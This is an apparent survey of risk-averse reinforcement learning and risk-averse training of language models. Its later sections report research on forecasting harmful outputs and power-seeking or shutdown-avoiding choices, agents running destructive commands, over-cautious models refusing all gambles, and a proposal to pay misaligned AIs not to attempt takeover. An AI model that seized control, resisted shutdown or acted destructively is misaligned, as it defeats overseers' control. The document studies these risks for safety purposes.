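Extreme value theory estimates rare losses from more common ones. Above a high enough threshold, the losses in many processes follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for its scale and one for how slowly its tail thins out. One can fit the distribution to these losses and extend it to levels with few or no observations.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) used this to train a neural network for CVaR at α = 0.001. The network traded a stock daily for 63 days to offset the risk of an option it had sold. Rare upward jumps in the stock price could cause large losses. A second, otherwise identical network learned from the ordinary CVaR estimate.

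| Hedging loss | Ordinary estimate | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All scenarios, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme scenarios, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme scenarios, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The extreme scenarios were 3,000 simulated price paths on which the option's payout was in the top 0.1%. The advantage in these scenarios appeared with training sets from 50,000 to 400,000 paths, although neither network improved steadily with more data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the gain in these selected scenarios does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

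The method works when large losses resemble smaller ones, as price jumps of different sizes do. It would not help with the risky action above, which returns exactly 10 until the disaster happens, so there are no smaller losses to extrapolate from.

### Chance and uncertainty about the model

Suppose an agent is unsure what p is, but believes there is a 1% chance that the risky action has a hidden defect. The probability p is 1 in 100 with the defect and zero without it. The overall probability of disaster on the first attempt is still 1 in 10,000, so any objective that depends only on the distribution of the return from that attempt gives the same value as when the agent knows that p is 1 in 10,000.

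The two cases differ once the agent can gather data. If p is known to be 1 in 10,000, 300 disaster-free trials change nothing. If the agent is instead unsure whether there is a defect, the same trials reduce the probability of a defect from 1% to about 0.05%. CVaR at 5% then rises from 8 to 9.9, and the agent can take the risk.

Some objectives are cautious only about uncertainty in the model. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates the expected return under each possible model and then takes the CVaR across models. At α = 0.05, the risky action scores 9.9 if p is known and 8 if a defect is possible, so only an agent that considers a defect possible plays safe. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies a quantile to the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities at every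 step, and its caution changes as data arrive. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) determines which risk measures on unknown probabilities still allow step-by-step planning.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, cover both kinds of uncertainty by applying CVaR to the total return while the agent updates its beliefs. They show that the opponent can make a bad model more likely, and bad luck within that model more likely, as long as the two factors multiply to at most 1/α. At α = 0.05, for instance, it can make the bad model four times as likely and the bad luck five times as likely. This result holds for any fixed policy. But their planning method extends Chow and colleagues' recursion over risk levels, and their problem includes ordinary MDPs as a special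 case, so Hau and colleagues' counterexample applies to the method too.

Prior beliefs let an agent account for a disaster it has never seen. If it starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, its estimate after N disaster-free trials is 1/(N + 2), so maximizing the expected return leads it to take the risk after about 5,000 such trials. If it instead assumes the highest p compatible with the data at 95% confidence, it takes the risk after about 15,000. A reliable upper limit on p can replace the trials. For example, if engineers can show from the design that p is below 1 in 100,000, an agent with CVaR at 5% can take the risk immediately. But these decisions depend on the prior or the limit, and when disasters are rare there is little data to check either.

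### Harms missing from the reward

Every calculation so far assumes that the reward includes the loss. Suppose instead that a bystander suffers the loss of 1,000 and nobody records it. The risky action then appears to return 10 every time, so every objective in the first table ranks it above a certain return of 9.8. More data would not help, because a million trials would contain about 100 disasters, all recorded as a return of 10.

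Recording only part of the harm can also reverse the choice. If the reward includes only 100 of the 1,000, CVaR at 5% values the risky action at 9.8, the same as the safe one. Under entropic risk with β = 0.01, the risky action's value rises from −106 to 9.98, and the agent takes the risk. Raising β could make the agent cautious again, but the designer would need to know how much harm was missing to choose the right value.

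Caution about unfamiliar events can protect against some harms that designers have not specified. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider an agent that keeps the most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then maximizes its worst-case expected return across these models. If an event has never happened, a model in which it leads to zero reward may fit the past as well as the true model does, so the agent has a reason to avoid the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause any event in a chosen broad class.

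Since such an agent rarely explores, it sometimes lets a human mentor choose its action. Over time its performance at least approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less. The guarantee requires the true environment to be among the models the agent considers, and it does not cover harms that have already occurred without affecting the reward. The exact method also takes too much computation to use. Cohen and Hutter point out that earlier methods, which plan for the worst transition probabilities within some margin of error, need approximate probabilities for every state. To get them, the agent would have to visit the failures it is supposed to avoid.

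### Constraints instead of a price

Under all the objectives in the first table, a high enough payoff can compensate for the disaster. Under CVaR at 5%, raising the payoff from 10 to 12 makes the risky action worth 10, and the agent takes it. Even under the worst-case objective, the agent takes the risk if the payoff exceeds 1,009.8. A constraint more directly expresses the aim of keeping disasters below a fixed rate whatever the reward.

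In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives several reward signals, maximizes one and treats the others as requirements (*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). A separate signal can count a harm that the main reward omits, provided someone can measure it. Suppose a risky action causes disaster 1 time in 10,000, and the average probability of disaster may not exceed 1 in 100,000 per decision. The agent can comply by taking the risky action one time in ten. To rule that out, the limit must apply to every action the agent takes.

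A common shortcut is to subtract a fixed penalty for each violation. In the example, the agent always takes the risk if the additional penalty is below 1,000 per disaster and never takes it if the penalty is above 1,000. At exactly 1,000 it is indifferent, so no penalty reliably produces the one-in-ten policy. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a similar example in which every penalty leads to a policy that either breaks the limit or stays further from it than necessary. They add that finding a suitable penalty can take many training runs, and that lowering it can look like routine tuning when it relaxes a safety requirement. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but acknowledge that a constraint satisfied in training may be violated on new data.

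*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares constraints with penalties for controlling heating and ventilation in simulated buildings. One controller had to keep every room within its comfort range whenever possible, while the other was penalized for each deviation. The penalty weight that did best on 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the constraint. On 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse, and in Phoenix 11.6% worse, because the cost of keeping rooms comfortable varied between buildings. When the researchers changed the score so that comfort was worth less than it cost, the penalty did up to 28% better. These results support constraints when meeting a requirement is worth more than it costs, but the controllers could predict room temperatures five minutes ahead, and a rare disaster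 may not be predictable even that far ahead.

A constraint does not reduce the data requirement. Confirming with 95% confidence that an action's disaster rate is below 1 in 100,000 still takes 300,000 disaster-free trials. A constraint on a risk measure also brings that measure's own sampling requirements. In *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, Ghosh and Moharrami (2025) maximize expected reward while keeping the entropic risk of a second signal above a limit. Their bounds on lost reward and constraint violation contain the factor (e^(βH) − 1)/β, which is about 220,000 for β = 0.1 and H = 100. Averaged per run, both bounds shrink only with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving them takes 16 times as many runs. The best policy may also need memory, although optimizing entropic risk alone does not require it.

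## Risk-averse training of language models and other agents

A language model writing text follows a policy in an MDP, so the same objectives apply to it as to a robot or a trading program. Recent experiments aim either to make a model's worst outputs less harmful or to make a model reluctant to gamble with resources such as money or computing time.

### How writing text becomes an MDP

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of a word, as the action. The transition is deterministic because choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. A second network scores the completed text, and this score is the main reward.

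The randomness comes from users' prompts and from the model, which draws each token from a probability distribution. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) estimates the model's randomness by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, after merging those that differ only in wording. The method works for models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface, but a thousand samples are too few to estimate the probability of an answer that occurs once in 10,000.

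Because the state contains the whole text, the model needs no additional memory to optimize a utility function or CVaR. For a given prompt, the only source of risk is the model's own sampling, so a model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would have both the best average and the best CVaR. In driving, by contrast, other road users create risks that no policy can remove. Risk-averse training in Greenberg and colleagues' driving game reduced the harm when the car ahead braked hard, but it could not prevent the braking.

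### Fine-tuning on the worst outputs

Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the larger GPT-J to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or to continue Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxic language. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the model on every text in a batch. The risk-averse version starts the same way, then gradually discards the best texts until only the worst 40% remain for film reviews (52 of the 128 in a batch), or the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments (26 of 128).

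The table compares the two versions. Higher scores are better, and "hardest prompts" are those whose own text scored below a cutoff. The averages over all prompts come from single training runs.

| Task and model | Hardest prompts, ordinary | Hardest prompts, risk-averse | All prompts, ordinary | All prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
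| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

Risk aversion did not lower the average score, but it made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising their perplexity by 4% to 7%. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to larger changes in the model. Larger changes could also explain why the average improved, since ordinary training might have reached the same scores if it had changed the model as much. The results also concern difficult prompts rather than rare bad answers to ordinary ones, and a tail of 20% or 40% is far from rare.

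*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the answers for each prompt separately. A small network predicts the threshold η for every prompt and risk level α, so training can use all sampled answers. The language model also receives α as an input, which lets an operator change the degree of caution without retraining. Using α to adjust some of the model's weights worked better than writing it into the prompt, and added only about 1% to the number of parameters.

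Their main tests used Pythia-70M, which is smaller than GPT-2. The first two rows below show models trained at a fixed α with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, and the last row shows the adjustable model set to the α used in the test.

| Training level α | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
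| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On harmlessness, training at α = 0.1 gave better results in both columns, so caution again cost nothing. The film reviews seem to show a cost, since the score for the worst 80% falls from 0.89 to 0.79. However, these scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. For the model trained at 0.9, Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.69 over the worst 60% of answers and 0.89 over the worst 80%. The answers between those two levels would then have to average

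(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49,

which is impossible. The only apparent evidence of a cost therefore needs checking.

### A penalty that hides the tail

Liu and colleagues' objective also has a theoretical weakness. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty that keeps the new model close to the original one. For an answer y with reward r(y), the score after the penalty is

G(y) = r(y) − c · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

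where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the new and the original model, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the average of G. The best policy for that goal makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/c), which gives every answer the same G.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a good answer, with reward 1, or a bad answer, with reward 0, and c is 1. The policy that maximizes the mean of G gives the good answer 73% of the time. G is then 1 − ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.62 for the good answer and 0 − ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.62 for the bad one. Since G is the same for both answers, its CVaR equals its mean at every α. CVaR cannot exceed the mean, and no other policy has a higher mean, so this policy also maximizes CVaR at every α, even though it gives the bad answer 27% of the time.

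In Liu and colleagues' experiments, α did affect the results. Under their theory, this is possible only because real networks and training fall short of the optimum. To make α matter even at the optimum, a designer can apply CVaR to the reward alone and then subtract the average penalty. In the example with α = 0.5, this would reduce the bad answers to 12%.

*DFPO* (2026) adds tail terms to the training of the network that predicts returns. One term compares the average of the lowest predicted quantiles with its target, and another does the same for the highest quantiles. Because both terms penalize errors in either direction, they make the predicted tails more accurate but do not by themselves favour safer outputs.

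### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Mathematical proofs and computer programs often come with an automatic check, so a user can generate many attempts and keep one that passes. Training for this purpose rewards the best of k attempts instead of the average. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 0.5 and k = 8, this is already 99.6%, so making individual attempts more reliable can barely increase the objective.

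For general scores, the expected best of k attempts is a distorted mean with w(p) = p^k. It gives the worst half of outcomes a total weight of 2^(−k), or about 0.4% for eight attempts, while CVaR at α = 0.5 gives that half all the weight. Maximizing the expected best of k attempts can therefore favor a gamble with very bad outcomes. Suppose the gamble in the coin example gives −1,000 or 5 with equal chance, instead of 0 or 5. Its mean is −497.5, but its expected best of nine attempts is 3.04, more than the safe option's 2.

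This objective is reasonable when failed attempts waste only computing time. It is dangerous for an agent that sends messages or changes files, because the harm from every attempt remains even if someone later selects the best one.

Best-of-many training, like risk-averse training, concentrates on hard problems. The slope of the success formula is k(1 − q)^(k−1). For k = 8, that is 5.6 when q is 0.05 but less than one in a million when q is 0.9. *RiskPO* (2025) has a similar emphasis, but achieves it by giving low-scoring quantiles extra weight and leaving the best samples out of the update. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, the scores are all equal and give no direction for improvement, as with the tied runs in Greenberg and colleagues' maze. *RiskPO* therefore adds up scores over bundles of problems, because these totals are less likely to tie.

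### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Earlier methods for rare outputs estimated how often a given prompt produces a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one tested.

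The forecast starts with the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a tiny probability can be measured, because the model calculates the probability of any specific text. The forecaster can therefore extrapolate from these small probabilities even if no test answer was harmful.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

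Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives 6.1, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 should have one of about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 requests. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error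 of a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. They varied the instructions that gave the model a job, such as medical assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points across all questions, and 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no tested instruction had made the unwanted choice more likely than not. A multiple-choice answer may differ from what the model would do in an open-ended task.

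All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from failed attempts break that assumption. For individual prompts, the researchers checked extrapolations by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a thousand prompts to billions requires a factor of a million or more.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for dangerous prompts instead of extrapolating to them. Its method, sequential Monte Carlo, repeatedly keeps the prompts with the most severe results and explores similar ones, while tracking how likely such prompts are in normal use. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach the worst 1 in 10,000. The researchers found severe tails in all ten open-weight models and both frontier models they tested. They tested the frontier models only for producing too much text.

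### The case for AI agents that avoid large gambles

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose risk aversion as a safeguard against misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to escape human control and seize resources. If it is risk-neutral and expects a 50% chance of success, it would prefer to cooperate only if people offered it more than half of what it could seize. A small but reliable payment could be enough for a sufficiently risk-averse AI.

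The proposal uses exponential utility, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. Let p be the probability that a rebellion succeeds and q the probability that people pay as promised. Suppose that the AI gets nothing if the rebellion fails or people break their promise, and that success would bring practically unlimited wealth. The AI then prefers any payment above

−(1/β) · ln(1 − p/q).

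With p = 0.50, q = 0.51 and β = 0.01 per dollar, $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If β is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought still considers affordable for a very capable AI.

The argument depends on exponential utility having an upper limit, which makes even the whole universe worth only slightly more than a modest sum. Risk aversion without an upper limit is not enough. An AI with a square-root utility would demand 96% of what a successful rebellion would bring, since 0.51 · √x must exceed 0.50 · √W, where x is the payment and W the prize. Exponential utility also simplifies training, because developers can reward the right choice without knowing the AI's wealth.

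Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With β = 0.01 it cooperates, but with β above about 0.07 it steals.

### Training at low stakes and testing at high ones

Developers could not train an AI by giving it a real choice about whether to take over the world. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* adds that future AIs may recognize fake gambles, so training may need real money, and therefore small amounts. Risk aversion learned from these small gambles would have to carry over to stakes far larger than any in training.

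In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on hypothetical prizes many orders of magnitude larger than the world economy. Before training, the model chose the cautious option about 2% of the time.

| Training method | Cautious choices at astronomical stakes |
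|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some exact ties among the options | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Shifting the model's internal activations | 39% |

The effect also appeared in other models, but even the best versions took the risky option about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trait is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe.

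A model can also answer high-stakes questions correctly without having learned the utility function. In one benchmark question, an AI with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing the $70,000 and otherwise wins $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing the same amount and otherwise wins $890,000. With β = 0.01, the possible loss outweighs either possible gain, so the correct answer is the gamble with the smaller chance of losing.

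The target is extremely risk-averse. In the same question, the first gamble has a mean gain of $14,280 but a certainty equivalent of about −$69,800, so an AI that followed the target exactly would rather give up nearly all its money than take the gamble. This much risk aversion may be tolerable when an AI manages its own small account, but not when it manages a company's budget.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different training method that uses no benchmark questions. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the description in its prompt acted as a teacher, and a second copy learned to give similar answers without seeing the description. They used two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

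The researchers tested whether the trait depended on the question format by hiding the decision inside a larger task, asking for a tool call, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or removing the list of options. On these variations, the best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark format. On the Gemma models, benchmark training did as well as character training or better. The comparison is somewhat biased towards character training, because each "best" model was the best of twelve versions.

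As a side effect, the training made all four models more willing to choose immediate rewards over larger later ones. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing every gamble in a test where accepting was slightly better. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed. Dhoot and colleagues got better results from statements about what kind of agent the model is than from rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

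Most of these tests measure what a model says it would choose, which may not match what it does. According to *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), models often recognize when asked that a command to delete every file is dangerous, but may still run it during a task. The gap persisted in more capable models. The tool-call test reduces this concern somewhat, but no money was at stake there either.

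### Objections to the proposal

The payment formula has no solution if p is at least q. An AI that is nearly certain of winning would therefore rebel whatever people offered. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker AIs, which would be less sure of success, to come first. People could pay these AIs to reveal their misalignment or to help with safety research.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the scheme might remove "warning shots", the failed rebellions that would alert people to the danger. The reply was that an AI could provide the same evidence in exchange for payment, without the damage. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on LessWrong, a commenter doubted that laboratory evidence would persuade people as much as a real attempt. One reply was that anyone with access to the AI could run a test by giving it money it may spend freely, instructing it to donate the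 money to a charity, and seeing whether it obeys. This works only if the AI believes that disobedience will have no consequences.

A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that paying AIs to confess might also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose, and compared it to paying workers for admitting that they had joined a banned organization. The reply was that the AI would be paid first and would reveal its aims by how it spent the money, so the payment would not depend on a confession.

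An AI trained to be cautious with its own resources could also become too cautious in its work for other people. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, risk aversion carried over to some extent to decisions about a user's money and about saving lives. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats choosing an agent's risk attitude as an alignment problem in its own right. A user who can afford to lose $100 may want an agent that takes good bets, and research often requires projects that will probably fail.

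Existing safety training may already make language models more risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty had this effect on their economic decisions. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. They warn that this caution can keep models from taking worthwhile risks.

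*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) finds that agents that must stop when their resources run out can become either risk-averse or risk-seeking as a result. For example, an agent that has no resources and needs 2 units to keep running will prefer a 40% chance of 2 units to a guaranteed 1, although the guaranteed option has the higher mean. Training an agent to be cautious about resources may therefore fail if its operator shuts it down whenever its budget runs low.
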